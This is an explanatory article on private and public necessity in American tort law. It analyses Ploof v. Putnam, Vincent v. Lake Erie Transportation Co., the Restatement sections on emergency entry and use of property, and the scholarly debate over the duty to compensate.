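# Private and Public Necessity in Tort and the Duty to Compensate

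## What do trespass, privilege and necessity mean?

Necessity is a tort doctrine that allows a person to enter, use or damage someone else's property in an emergency without permission. The usual example is a boat caught in a storm on a lake. The nearest shelter is a private dock owned by a stranger, who has not given permission to use it. The skipper ties up there anyway. The boat survives the night, but it breaks the dock as the waves throw it against the planks.

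In most American courts, a skipper who ties up to someone else's dock in a storm has done nothing unlawful, and the dock owner has no right to cast the boat off. The skipper must still pay for any damage to the dock. Someone who tears out the same dock to keep a fire from spreading to the town has also acted lawfully, but will usually owe the owner nothing. Graziano (2023), writing in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, finds the boat cases puzzling even without the fire, because a wealthy man may not turn a boat full of vagrants away from his dock in a storm, yet another boat owner has to pay for damaging a dock by "a legally identical action". The two cases are *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), on the dock owner's duty to let the boat stay, and *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), on the boat owner's duty to pay.

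### The torts, and where their definitions come from

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue the wrongdoer, usually for money, called damages. The same act can also be a crime, which the state prosecutes. American tort law is mostly common law, which judges have built case by case and which differs somewhat from state to state. For a single statement of it, lawyers turn to a Restatement, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. The American Law Institute (2025) describes its Restatements as reflecting the law as it stands "or might appropriately be stated by a court", which gives the drafters some room to improve the law. The Institute's members and governing Council approve the rules, comments and illustrations, but the drafting scholars alone are responsible for the notes that follow, as the Institute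 explains in *What is inside a Restatement?* (2025). Courts don't have to follow Restatements, though law students learn early to treat them as "highly persuasive", as Balganesh observed in *Relying on Restatements* (2022).

The Institute revises these books slowly and in pieces, so the current texts come from different decades. Courts commonly quote the sections on necessity in the Second Restatement of Torts, which were published in 1965. The Institute's newsletter, the *ALI Reporter* (2026), announced the Third Restatement's volume on intentional torts to persons and reported that the Third series will replace the Second only when the whole series is complete. The newest definition of trespass to land is in a separate project, the *Restatement of the Law Fourth, Property*, which is unfinished, though the members approved its core trespass sections in 2021.

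Under that definition, which Schremmer (2025) reproduces, a person commits trespass to land by intentionally entering land in another's possession, causing a person or thing to enter it, remaining on it, or failing to remove something they have a duty to remove. Possession here means effective control of the land and a manifest intention to keep others out, so a tenant has it just as an owner living there would. Permission and legal justification are defences. Entry alone is enough for the tort, so someone who crosses a lawn without leaving a mark has still committed it, and a court can award nominal damages, a token sum that acknowledges the infringement of the right. A trespasser who causes harm is ordinarily liable for that as well.

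"Intentionally" means only that the trespasser intends to be in that place, not that they know it belongs to someone else. *Trespass to Land and Intent Required for Trespass to Land*, the drafters' comment on the rule published in The ALI Adviser, gives the example of a walker who makes a reasonable mistake about a boundary. The walker is liable for compensatory damages, which cover a loss, but not for the punitive damages that many states allow against wilful wrongdoers.

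Movable things, or chattels, get weaker protection than land. Trespass to chattels means intentionally dispossessing someone of a chattel, or using or meddling with it while it is in that person's possession. According to *Restatement 2d on Torts*, a set of extracts from Lewis & Clark Law School, the actor is liable only if they dispossess the holder, impair the chattel's condition, quality or value, deprive the holder of its use for a substantial time, or harm the holder or some person or thing in which the holder has a legally protected interest. Sitting on a stranger's parked bicycle for a minute without permission is therefore not an actionable tort, even though standing on the stranger's lawn for that long would be.

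Conversion is interference with a chattel serious enough that the actor owes its full value. The Institute's *§ 222A What Constitutes Conversion* (1965) likens the result to a forced sale, in which the defendant pays the full price and takes title. No fixed line separates conversion from trespass to chattels, so courts weigh how long and how completely the actor controlled the chattel, whether he acted in good faith, whether he meant to assert a right against the owner, how far he interfered with the owner's control, and what harm, expense and inconvenience followed. A dealer who has a customer's car to sell converts it if he drives it 2,000 miles on his own business, but not if he drives it ten miles.

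An emergency can involve more than one of these torts. Cohan (2007), in *Private and Public Necessity and the Violation of Property Rights*, uses the stock example of a backpacker lost in bad weather who breaks into an empty cabin and eats the food there. Without a justification, entering the cabin would be trespass to land, and eating the food would be conversion because it can't be returned.

Liability can be based on fault or it can be strict. Liability for fault depends on some failing, such as carelessness (in legal terms, negligence) or a wrongful purpose. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm that does not depend on having acted carelessly or wrongly. In one of the Institute's illustrations of conversion, a diner leaves a restaurant with another customer's hat, honestly believing it to be his own. If he notices the mistake on the pavement and returns the hat immediately, he has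 not converted it. If the wind blows it down an open manhole before he can return it, he has converted it and must pay for it. The diner's liability and that of the walker who mistook the boundary come close to strict liability, since each may owe money despite having behaved sensibly.

Neither of them, however, had any right to do what he did, whereas the skipper in the storm did. The skipper knew the dock was not his, used it on purpose, and handled the boat well. He was entitled to be there but must still pay. Scholars disagree about what kind of liability this is, and much of the theoretical writing on necessity is an attempt to explain it.

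### What a privilege changes

A privilege is a legal justification that makes an otherwise tortious act lawful. In *Schultz v. Elm Beverage Shoppe* (1988), the Supreme Court of Ohio referred to circumstances that "justify, or excuse" conduct, and said that courts recognise a privilege where the conduct furthers an interest of social importance. "Justify" is the better word for necessity, because a justification makes the act itself permissible, and so limits what other people may do to stop it, while an excuse only relieves the actor of blame for a wrongful act.

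The 1962 Massachusetts case *Rossi v. Del Duca* shows this effect. As Cohan recounts it, a girl walking home from school fled from a large dog by cutting across a field behind a stranger's house, where the stranger's dog attacked her. A state statute made dog owners pay for injuries regardless of fault, except to people who were trespassing. The girl had entered without permission, but the court held that she had a privilege to be there, so the exception did not defeat her claim.

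The same reasoning applies to force. A possessor may ordinarily use moderate force against an intruder, after asking the intruder to stop if there is time. The first condition in a 2020 draft of the Third Restatement, published by The ALI Adviser, is that the intruder is "not privileged" to be there. An owner who throws out someone sheltering from a storm may therefore be sued, and *Necessity*, a one-page summary for students from Lewis & Clark Law School, names battery and trespass as the likely claims.

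A privilege can be complete or incomplete. Both kinds make the act lawful, but only a complete privilege removes the duty to pay for the harm it causes. For example, a person who uses reasonable force in self-defence does not owe the attacker's medical bills. The Lewis & Clark Law School summary instead treats private necessity as no defence once the actor has done actual damage. This is right that the actor must pay, but it fits badly with the summary's next rule, that the owner may not eject the person doing the damage, because owners may eject ordinary trespassers. The term "incomplete privilege" is awkward, but it covers both the actor's duty to pay and the rule against ejecting them.

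Philosophers similarly distinguish infringing a right from violating it. A person infringes a right by doing what it forbids, and violates it if they do so without justification. On the usual American view, the skipper infringes the dock owner's right but does not violate it.

### Private and public necessity

Private necessity means using or damaging another's property to save oneself, a particular other person, or their property. Public necessity means using or damaging property to avert a disaster that threatens the community. The distinction depends on whose interest the actor is protecting, not on whether the actor holds public office. Cohan states that either public authorities or private individuals may act under public necessity, so a shopkeeper who pulls down a shed to stop a fire from reaching the town has the public privilege. An off-duty police officer who ties up a family boat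 at a stranger's dock has only the private one. Necessity is also private when someone breaks a window to rescue a neighbour's child, because the act, though unselfish, protects a particular person.

The line between private and public necessity is less clear for mid-sized groups, because neither definition gives a number of people at which a group becomes a community. *Defenses Against the Intentional Torts*, a CALI casebook chapter, quotes the legal scholar Monica Eppinger on volunteers who take over vacant premises to give medical care to irregular migrants. She writes that they would plead public necessity but would succeed only by showing an imminent threat to the public, such as a deadly epidemic, so a good cause that benefits many people is not enough. She also doubts that courts would extend either privilege to people who move into empty buildings because they have nowhere to live.

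The table sets the two privileges beside an ordinary trespass to land.

| | Ordinary trespass | Private necessity | Public necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the act lawful? | No | Yes | Yes |
| May the owner resist? | Yes, with proportionate force that is not deadly | No | No |
| Are nominal damages due? | Yes | No | No |
| Must the actor pay for actual harm? | Yes | Usually yes | Usually no |

If the storm passes and the dock is undamaged, the skipper owes nothing, whereas an ordinary trespasser would still owe nominal damages, a token sum. FindLaw, a legal information site, adds that a person who proves private necessity also avoids punitive damages. The skipper therefore has to pay only the cost of any actual harm.

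This is the usual American statement, and each "usually" has exceptions. Statutes sometimes require payment after public necessity. The US Constitution also requires just compensation when the government's acquisition or destruction of private property counts as a taking, but courts disagree about when an emergency measure is one. Some scholars reject parts of the table. Some other countries, including some that share the common law, have not adopted it. An entry in the University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki reports that English and Canadian courts broadly accept public necessity, but that it remains uncertain whether private necessity is a defence there. It also describes a proposal to split the last column so that private individuals who act for the public would owe nothing and public authorities would pay on the community's behalf.

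### Self-defence, accident and consent

Necessity is one of several reasons why a person who damages property may escape liability, and the others rest on different facts.

In self-defence, the person harmed is the one who created the danger. If the dock owner comes at the skipper with a boathook and the skipper knocks him down, few people think the skipper should compensate him. A similar point applies if the owner's barge breaks loose and bears down on the boat, and the skipper damages it in fending it off. The dock, by contrast, posed no threat to anyone. The Minnesota judges in *Vincent* distinguished cases in which the plaintiff's own property was the menace, and the Second Restatement contains a related exception under which a person who enters under private necessity need not pay if the possessor's own tort or carelessness caused the danger. Pure necessity puts the loss on someone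 who had no part in the emergency, so compensation is much harder to dismiss than in self-defence.

In an unavoidable accident, nobody chooses the harm. Suppose a boat's engine fails without warning and the wind drives the boat into a dock. Trespass requires an intention to make contact with the property, so the skipper has not trespassed and needs no privilege. He would be liable only if he had been careless, for instance by ignoring a fault in the engine. In *Vincent*, the majority accepted that the owner of a disabled ship thrown against a dock by a storm would not be liable, but it held the shipowner liable because the crew had deliberately kept the ship where it was. The distinction can be hard to apply, and one judge dissented on the ground that the damage in *Vincent* was itself an inevitable accident.

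Consent removes the conflict between the parties. If the dock owner waves the boat in, the skipper may rely on the gesture, because words or conduct that a reasonable person would take as permission count as permission. Under the Second Restatement's rule, which CALI reprints, a person who effectively consents to conduct cannot recover in tort for harm resulting from it. The owner can also set terms, and the consent covers only what those terms allow. If the owner lets a skipper moor for an hour and a storm then traps the boat until morning, the skipper has permission for the first hour and must rely on necessity for the rest of the night.

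## What did Ploof v. Putnam and Vincent v. Lake Erie decide?

The family in *Ploof v. Putnam* tied up at a stranger's dock without permission. The steamship in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* was already unloading at a dock, by arrangement with the dock's owners, when the storm began. Lawyers now read the two cases as one rule, but each court decided a narrower dispute.

### Ploof v. Putnam

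Sylvester Ploof alleged that on 13 November 1904 he was sailing a loaded sloop on Lake Champlain with his wife and two young children when a violent storm blew up. He tied the sloop to a dock on an island belonging to Henry Putnam, but Putnam's servant, who was in charge of the island, untied it. The storm drove the sloop ashore and destroyed it, throwing the family into the water and onto the rocks and injuring them. Ploof had not yet proved any of this when Justice Munson gave the Supreme Court of Vermont's judgment in *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908).

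Ploof sued on two counts. The first, in trespass, alleged that Putnam, through his servant, wilfully cast off the sloop. The second, in "case", a forerunner of the modern negligence claim, alleged that Putnam had a duty to let the sloop tie up and stay until the storm passed, and that his servant carelessly and wrongfully disregarded that duty. Putnam demurred to both counts, arguing that Ploof had no legal claim even if everything he alleged was true. The trial judge rejected the demurrer, and Putnam took the issue to the Supreme Court.

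Munson answered it from older cases. A farmer whose dog chased trespassing sheep off his land and into the next field was not liable, because he had called the dog back and a dog can't stop instantly. A traveller who finds the highway blocked may go around over neighbouring land. In Massachusetts, a man who went onto someone else's beach to save a stranded boat for its owner had not trespassed. Munson wrote that the doctrine applied "with special force" to saving human life. He described an English case of 1609 in which a barge passenger lawfully threw another man's casket overboard in a storm, which is harder to justify than mooring to a dock to save a family.

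Putnam's lawyers also raised two technical objections. The first was that Ploof had not alleged that he lacked an equally safe mooring nearby, such as a tree or a rock. The court thought this was covered by his allegation that the storm compelled him to use the dock, and it left the details for trial. The second was that the servant might have been acting for some purpose of his own, in which case Putnam would not be responsible. The court read the complaint as alleging that the servant was doing his job. Both counts stood, and the case went to trial.

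Nobody had alleged any harm to the dock, and Putnam was not claiming any money, so the court had no reason to consider what Ploof would have owed for damage. It decided only that a person in such danger may tie up at a private dock, and that an owner who casts the boat off may have to pay for the resulting harm.

A jury found for Ploof in 1909 and awarded him $650 of the $3,000 he had claimed, according to *Cases in Context*, Vogel's (2001) history of the dispute. Putnam appealed again, arguing this time that the caretaker, Albert Williams, had acted outside his employment. In a second decision, *Ploof v. Putnam* (1910), Justice Powers reviewed Williams's evidence. Putnam had written to Williams that he did not care to have boats at the dock, as there was good anchorage there. Williams testified that he threw off the line to carry out those orders and told Ploof so, and that Ploof swore at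 him and threatened him. Powers held that a caretaker with sole charge of an island has implied authority to keep intruders off it. He reasoned that casting off a line would ordinarily have been lawful and only the storm made it wrongful, so Putnam was liable as if he had done it himself. Putnam then sought a new trial on fresh evidence. The Supreme Court of Vermont dismissed his petition in a third ruling, *Ploof v. Putnam* (1910), because the man who had prepared his case swore that he had searched diligently for witnesses but did not say how.

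Vogel uncovered many facts about the parties that the judges left out. The Ploofs were a poor, landless family of French-Canadian descent who lived on their boat and carried firewood and small cargoes around the lake. The owners of the new summer houses along the shore called them pirates and accused them of stealing. Putnam was a millionaire who had not visited his island for seven years. In Vogel's account, Williams untied the boat because he knew the family's reputation.

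The evidence for that motive is thin. It is largely local lore, the trial transcript is missing, and Williams swore that he was following orders. As Vogel points out, Putnam never argued that the Ploofs had endangered his property. Both accounts could be partly true, since a caretaker told to keep boats away might enforce that order more readily against people he took for thieves. The motive mattered legally because, under the test Powers applied, Putnam would not have been liable if Williams had acted purely out of a private grudge.

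### Vincent v. Lake Erie

On 27 November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm came in from the northeast. By ten that night, when the crew finished unloading, the wind was blowing at 50 miles an hour and still rising. The ship signalled for a tug, but the storm was too severe for one to come. Navigation in the harbour practically stopped until the morning of the 29th. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock, and whenever a rope chafed or broke they replaced it, sometimes with a larger one. The wind and waves kept lifting the ship and throwing it against the dock. A jury put the damage to the dock at $500. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld that verdict, with two judges dissenting.

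The dock owners sued for $1,200, according to the headnote to the report of the Supreme Court of Minnesota (1910). They alleged that the company had been negligent in keeping the ship at the dock. Justice O'Brien, writing for the majority, disagreed that the company had been negligent. Ships commonly used that berth, and it would have been safe in any storm that people could reasonably have expected. One witness thought that the crew could have hauled the ship into a slip, and that at worst it would have blown ashore on soft mud. But he had not been in Duluth that night, and the law required only ordinary care. The crew had shown "good judgment and prudent seamanship" by holding fast to the dock.

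The shipping company argued that this should have been the end of the case. According to the dissenting judge, the parties had assumed at trial that liability would depend on whether a careful master would have moved the ship earlier. O'Brien held that the only question for the jury had been the amount of the damage, so the dock owners won even though their argument that the ship should have been moved earlier had failed.

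O'Brien's other argument was that the crew had "deliberately and by their direct efforts" held the ship where it would damage the dock. He accepted that the storm had suspended the ordinary rules of property, and that harm to property in such conditions, without anyone's direct intervention, is an act of God for which nobody is liable. That covers a disabled ship thrown against a dock, and a ship that drifts into another boat or dock after its ropes part without negligence. But here the company had used the dock to save its own more valuable property, and O'Brien concluded that it should pay for the injury.

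To support this, O'Brien imagined that the crew had found a valuable cable lying on the dock and used it to moor the ship more securely. However justified they were, he thought, nobody would deny that the owner could recover its value. This is probably the most persuasive passage in the opinion, since wearing down a dock in a night is not very different from wearing out a cable. The crew did have permission to use the dock, though, and would have had none to take the cable. O'Brien also mentioned theologians who hold that a starving man may take food without moral guilt. He said the man would still have to pay for it once he could, but he cited no court that had ordered anyone in that position to pay.

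The two decisions he did cite support him less than he suggested. One was the Minnesota Supreme Court's *DePue v. Flateau* (1907). Orlando Depue, a cattle buyer, called at the Flateaus' farm on a very cold January evening, and the father invited him to stay for supper. Depue fell ill after the meal. He said that he fainted, asked to stay the night and was refused, but the family denied that he had asked. He was too weak to hold the reins, so the son put them over his shoulders and started the horses towards home, seven miles away. A farmer found him by the roadside the next morning, nearly frozen to death, and he later lost several fingers. The trial court dismissed his claim. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the family owed a sick guest reasonable care not to expose him to danger, and that a jury should have heard the case.

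O'Brien asked whether Depue, if the family had housed him and paid for a doctor, could have refused to pay them back. Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, agrees that he would have owed the cost of the medical care but doubts that he would have owed anything for a night's shelter. The court in *DePue* had no such claim before it. *DePue* also concerned liability for carelessness, whereas O'Brien had just found that the crew of the *Reynolds* were not careless.

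The other decision was *Ploof*. O'Brien wrote that if the sloop had stayed and damaged the dock, "we believe" its owner would have been liable. The Vermont judges had not said so, and Christie points out that the barge case they relied on suggests the opposite. In that case, the English court said that when a storm alone causes the danger, everyone must bear his own loss to save a life.

Sussmann (1967), in *The Defence of Private Necessity and the Problem of Compensation*, identifies two older cases that would have given O'Brien slightly better support. In 1832 an English judge remarked that if someone leaves your goods on another person's land and the occupier won't return them, you may enter and take them but must pay for any damage. A Pennsylvania court said much the same in 1841. Both remarks were dicta, meaning the judges did not need them to decide their cases, but they show that judges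 had combined a right to enter with a duty to pay well before *Vincent*.

Neither opinion in *Vincent* mentions any danger to the crew. Christie argues that there probably was none, since the men could safely go out and replace the ropes, and the only evidence about the worst outcome was the witness's testimony about a muddy bank. O'Brien did not accept that the witness had settled the matter, and the judges' silence does not show that a ship adrift in that wind would have been safe. Still, he treated the case as one of property against property. Lives were at risk in *Ploof* but the dock was not damaged, and no life was shown to be at risk when the dock in *Vincent* was damaged, so neither court had to decide whether someone who damages property to save a life must pay for it. The Restatement's drafters later wrote a rule requiring payment.

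### The dissent and the replaced ropes

Justice Lewis, joined by Justice Jaggard, called the damage an inevitable accident because the ship was lawfully at the dock when the storm broke and the master could not have left without endangering it. If the master had taken due care, he was not at fault, and Lewis saw no other basis for making his employer pay.

Lewis also thought the majority had made liability depend on the ropes. He read their opinion as conceding that the company would have owed nothing if the first ropes had held, or if the master had used the stronger ones from the start. On that reading, if two ships did the same damage to a dock overnight, one held by thick ropes that needed no attention and the other by thinner ropes that the crew had to keep replacing, only the second ship's owner would pay. Since the majority agreed that nobody could have foreseen how bad the storm would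 be, Lewis asked why the master should have had to foresee it and use the stronger ropes at the outset.

O'Brien did not reply, but it isn't clear that he had admitted what Lewis said. In O'Brien's own example, the ropes part and the ship drifts into another boat or dock, a harm that nobody chose. The court's syllabus, the short statement of its ruling printed above the opinion, covers a master who "maintains her moorings" to save his ship after unloading, and it does not mention new ropes. On this reading, both of the imaginary shipowners must pay, because both masters chose to stay. O'Brien had found that the *Reynolds* would "doubtless" have drifted away if the crew had cast off, so staying did cause the damage. Christie nevertheless agrees with Lewis that there would have been no liability if the first ropes had held, and he criticises the legal philosopher Jules Coleman for discussing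 *Vincent* without noticing this.

The syllabus gives the more sensible rule. A master who sees his ship battering the dock and leaves the ropes alone is relying on the dock just as much as one who sends a man out with a new rope. But under that rule, it is harder to identify what the company did that would have been a tort without the emergency. Leaving an old rope in place, unlike tying a new one, is a failure to move the ship rather than an act, and it can be a trespass only if the ship no longer had permission to be there.

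It is hard to tell whether the ship's permission to be at the dock covered its stay through the storm. The shipping company claimed that the dock owners had chosen the berth and that part of the cargo was for them. The storm began during the unloading, when the ship plainly had permission to be there. By ten o'clock the unloading was over and the ship could not leave. Christie thinks the dissent would certainly have been right if there had still been cargo on board. The permission may have ended with the unloading, in which case necessity allowed the ship to remain. Or the dock owners may have agreed to its staying through a storm when they let a steamship unload on Lake Superior in late November.

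Lewis took the second view. He wrote that a person who builds a dock out to navigable water and contracts for a ship to moor there takes the risk of storm damage that due care could not have prevented. The company's lawyers had gone further. According to a case summary, *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company*, they argued that an owner who invites ships to a wharf and charges for the security it offers must provide adequate means of holding them. The most serious gap in O'Brien's opinion is that he did not discuss the terms on which the ship was there. But Lewis's argument applies only to owners who have agreed to take the risk. It would not have helped Ploof if his sloop had damaged Putnam's dock, because Putnam had made no such agreement.

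Christie believes the Minnesota judges also overlooked a decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. In *River Wear Commissioners v. Adamson* (1877), a ship trying to reach a dock in a violent storm ran aground, and rescuers took the crew off. When the tide rose, the empty ship struck the dock and did more than £2,800 in damage. Lord Blackburn compared the owner of a pier beside a waterway to a shopkeeper whose window is broken by a passing carriage. Each must bear the loss unless someone caused it wilfully or through negligence.

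This is weaker evidence against *Vincent* than Christie suggests. The Lords were deciding whether a statute had changed the ordinary rule, and Sussmann classes Blackburn's statement of that rule as a dictum. More importantly, nobody was on board to hold the ship against the dock. The facts match O'Brien's example of the disabled ship, where he too would have let the loss fall on the dock owner. Christie's modern example, in which a storm throws a visitor's parked car against a friend's house, also matches it, because the visitor has not tied the car to the house. Blackburn's rule leaves open whether a crew who knowingly keep a ship pounding against a dock are damaging it "wilfully".

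The Exchequer Court of Canada had to compare the two situations directly in *Munn and Company Limited v. The Motor Vessel Sir John Crosbie* (1967). The ship was unloading coal at a wharf in Newfoundland when a gale blew up. At first the wind pushed it away from the wharf, and the crew put out extra ropes. Some hours later the wind changed direction and pressed the ship against the wharf, which gave way. Sussmann records that the parties agreed on a repair cost of $6,500. The trial judge found no negligence and dismissed the claim. The wharf owner's lawyers apparently learned of *Vincent* only afterwards, from an editor's note published with his judgment, and relied on it in their appeal.

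The appeal failed. The Exchequer Court of Canada explained that in Duluth the crew had renewed the ropes and so kept the ship where it could pound the dock. In Newfoundland the wind alone did the damage, and the extra ropes neither pressed the ship against the wharf nor held it there. Looking at whether the crew's actions caused the harm is a better test than counting ropes, but it still would not settle the case of a ship whose first ropes hold all night. The judges said that a decision not to move such a ship may be evidence of negligence but is not in itself a trespass, and that if they had to choose they would be inclined to follow Lewis. They also refused to let the wharf owner rely on *Vincent*, because it had pleaded only negligence, as the dock owners in Duluth had.

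## When may someone use another's property in an emergency, and may the owner resist?

The Vermont court in *Ploof* held that a family caught in a storm could tie up at a stranger's dock, but it gave no general test for other emergencies. The American Law Institute wrote one in the Restatement of Torts. Section 197 covers entry on land, and section 263 covers the use or destruction of movable property. The Institute published both sections in 1934 and widened them in 1965.

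### The conditions

Under section 197, which Cohan reprints, a person may enter or remain on another's land if this "is or reasonably appears to be necessary to prevent serious harm". The harm may be to the person who enters, the possessor of the land or someone else, or to the property of any of them. A person may therefore land on a stranger's beach to save a drifting boat. Avoiding a puddle does not justify entry, although Christie remarks that people in places without pavements often step onto the edges of lawns and few owners mind.

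The danger must also be real or reasonably apparent. In *Rossi v. Del Duca* (1962), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts considered the case of eight-year-old Patricia Rossi, who ran from a Weimaraner down a side street, found that it was a dead end, and cut across a field where Ernest Del Duca kept two Great Danes. She was a frightened child, and the Weimaraner stood between her and the only way home, so a jury could find that her entry reasonably appeared necessary. The judges did not ask whether the dog would really have bitten her. A reasonable mistake about the danger does not destroy the privilege, but someone who panics for no good reason is an ordinary trespasser.

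Using another's property is not "necessary" if the person had a safe and lawful alternative, so Putnam's lawyers objected that Ploof had not ruled out mooring to a nearby tree or rock.

A rescuer also has no privilege to enter land if he knows, or has reason to know, that the person he means to help does not want help. The landowner's refusal matters only if he is the person being helped. If the owner of the stranded boat in the Massachusetts beach case had told the rescuer to leave it alone, the rescuer would have had no privilege under section 197. A refusal by the owner of the beach would have made no difference, just as Putnam's refusal could not defeat Ploof's privilege to save his own family.

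Section 263 applies a similar test to chattels. Using, taking or destroying them must be "reasonable and necessary" to protect a person or property from serious harm. The 1934 version covered only threats of death or serious bodily harm, and the Institute expressed no opinion on whether someone could destroy another's goods to save property. The 1965 version permits such destruction and also lets the actor take goods over the holder's objection. Its illustrations include a man hurt in a car accident who uses a bystander's scarf as a tourniquet although the bystander objects, and a patient who takes medicine from a pharmacist who refuses to sell it.

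The Reporter, the scholar in charge of the drafting, admitted in his notes that there was "scarcely any authority" for section 263 and rested it largely on an analogy with section 197. He cited two cases, but neither supports destroying an innocent person's goods to save one's own. In the 1609 decision about the casket thrown from a barge, lives were at stake. In the other case, a runaway barge lodged in a bridge and broke up when the bridge's owner dislodged it, so the property destroyed was itself the danger.

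The privilege to enter land to save goods is much older. In *Broad v. Anderson*, a Massachusetts court quoted an earlier judgment's description of it as "a very ancient rule of the Common Law". The difference makes sense, because crossing a beach to fetch a boat usually does the beach's owner no harm, while destroying a neighbour's goods to save your own leaves the neighbour with the loss, at least until you pay for it.

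Older cases also leave some doubt about threats from other people. In *Gilbert v. Stone* (1648), twelve armed men threatened to kill the defendant unless he went onto the plaintiff's land and took his horse. The English court held that the threat was no defence. The Restatement's drafters thought this consistent with an incomplete privilege, because someone with that privilege must still pay for what he takes. Christie answers that the court also allowed damages for the entry, though there was no sign of harm to the land, and a privileged entrant would owe nothing for a harmless entry. His reading fits the facts better. But the defendant was obeying an order to wrong someone, which is different from running into a garden to escape an attacker. As worded, section 197 covers the person escaping, because it makes no exception for dangers that people cause.

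### Fences, houses and heirlooms

Even a necessary act can be out of proportion to the danger. In 1934 the drafters of section 197 allowed entry into buildings "other than a dwelling". In 1965 they added dwellings, but commented that a person may need a stronger reason to enter a home than to enter other premises. In their example, it may be reasonable to break through a neighbour's fence to save your dog from drowning in his pond, but not to break into his house to free the same dog from temporary confinement.

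The two situations differ in the danger to the dog as well as in the building, since the dog in the pond is about to die and the dog in the house is only shut in. The example therefore doesn't settle whether you could break into the house if it were on fire with the dog inside. You probably sometimes could, because the drafters treated a building's use as a home as a factor to weigh, not as a bar. Cohan concludes more modestly from their comments that an emergency might justify breaking into a barn but not into the farmhouse.

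Using an empty holiday cabin in an emergency is easier to justify than using a family's house, and local custom can make it easier still. Christie cites the writer John McPhee, who describes how people in remote parts of Alaska customarily leave cabins unlocked and stocked with food for those in need. A plane crash survivor who eats that food has something close to the owner's permission, and so hardly needs the privilege of necessity.

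For chattels, the drafters commented that a person whose own item is of small value "may not be privileged" to destroy a far more valuable one to protect it. Christie tests this with a hypothetical about a Van Gogh and a Bible that one family has handed down for 350 years. In heavy rain, the Bible's owner wants to shield it with the canvas, while the painting's owner wants to stuff the Bible into a crack in the wall to keep the painting dry. If each can plausibly say that his own property matters more, it is unclear whether the privilege goes to whoever grabs the other's property first.

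Cohan's statement of the doctrine makes this worse because it requires the interest protected to be greater than, "or at least equal to", the one invaded, so both owners could claim a privilege when their interests are equal. A court could avoid this by requiring a clearly greater harm on one side and otherwise leaving each owner with what he has. That would not answer the objection of the Supreme Court of Louisiana, in a decision that Christie quotes, that letting the owner of the more valuable property sacrifice the other's "would lead to great injustice". The court thought a fair comparison would also have to consider which owner could better afford the loss, a test that might favor a poor man's shed over a rich man's yacht.

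*Vincent* is the main authority on the other side, but Christie denies that it was a privilege case. In his view, the crew knowingly damaged the dock and the company had to pay. That is hard to reconcile with O'Brien's statement that the storm had suspended the ordinary rules of property. Still, nobody in *Vincent* tried to cast the ship off, so the court did not have to decide whether the dock owners could have done so to save their dock.

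### What the owner may not do

A possessor loses the ordinary right to throw an intruder out when the intruder has a privilege. In *Rossi*, the judges quoted a draft comment to section 197 under which the possessor has a duty to let the person "come and remain there and hence is not privileged to resist". They added that the privilege "destroys the possessor's immunity from liability in resisting the intrusion", and cited *Ploof*.

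Del Duca did not set the dogs on Patricia and may not have known she was there, so he had not resisted her entry in any ordinary sense. The state's dog statute excluded anyone who was trespassing, committing another tort, or teasing, tormenting or abusing the dog, and Patricia had to prove that she had done none of these things. The judges assumed that the legislature had meant to let people keep dogs as protection against trespassers, but did not believe it had meant to bar a claim like hers. They therefore upheld the jury's verdicts for her and for her father, who had paid her medical bills. The case is good authority that a person acting from private necessity is not a trespasser, but *Ploof* is better authority on resistance because Putnam's caretaker deliberately untied the boat.

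Under section 197, the owner's only duty is not to interfere. The section does not require a dock owner to throw a line to a struggling boat or put the family up for the night.

Having to stand aside can be hard on an owner who cannot know about the emergency. A reasonable mistake protects the person who enters, but according to a leading American textbook by Page Keeton and colleagues, quoted by Christie, it does not protect an owner who uses force in the mistaken belief that the intruder has no privilege. The 2020 draft of the Third Restatement, published by The ALI Adviser, seems to keep this difference. An owner who uses force needs only a reasonable belief that someone is intruding, but the intrusion must in fact be unprivileged. A householder who wakes to find a stranger climbing through the window in a blizzard and pushes him back out may therefore be liable, even though most people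 would have done the same. He would have a better defence if he reasonably believed that the stranger was about to attack him, because self-defence is a separate privilege.

### Force against an owner who resists

The 1965 Restatement forbids the owner to resist, and a comment adds that the person entering has a "subsidiary privilege to use reasonable force" against the possessor or anyone else in the way. Cohan imagines his dog drowning in a neighbour's pool. The neighbour blocks the path, perhaps unaware of the emergency, and there is no time to explain. On the Restatement's view, Cohan may push past him, though Cohan thinks he would have to pay for the flowerbed he trampled and any medical treatment the neighbour needed.

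The Reporter conceded that "direct authority is lacking" for a privilege to force one's way past a resisting owner, but argued that the privilege of entry would be ineffective without it. His concession also covered breaking into enclosures and buildings. Almost everyone accepts the standard example of the backpacker who breaks into a cabin, but it therefore rests on little more than the drafters' own reasoning. The only case they cited that is close to a break-in is *People v. Roberts* (1956), in which California police heard moans from a flat, got no answer when they knocked and had the manager let them in. Christie points out that this is far from a private person forcing his way past a resisting householder.

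Christie develops the objection with an example from Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will fall into a coma without it. While Carla, another diabetic, is out, he enters her house, makes sure he is leaving enough for her daily dose, and takes what he needs. Coleman thinks Hal is justified as long as he compensates her. Christie asks what happens if Carla comes home and says no. Carla might doubt that Hal has worked out her dose correctly, or worry about how soon she can replace what he takes. Christie believes she may legally refuse and defend the insulin with moderate force, and that Hal could be prosecuted for assault and theft if he takes it by force.

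Defenders of the Restatement would reply that Carla has no right to defend the insulin, because Hal's privilege has suspended it. Christie looked at the two cases that Keeton and his colleagues cite for that claim. In one, the plaintiff had entered land to recover his own belongings, and in the other he was recovering his own livestock. Neither had tried to take something that everyone agreed belonged to the other person.

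Christie also objects to the power the Restatement gives private people. Governments can take private property for public use if they pay for it, a power called eminent domain. Christie asks how private individuals can "so cavalierly" receive the same power. He is writing about people who destroy someone else's property to save their own, and he accepts that property may be destroyed to save a life. But the comparison also fits the use of force. A government must have a public purpose and must pay, whereas the person at the door judges his own case in his own favour, and the owner is paid only if that person has the money.

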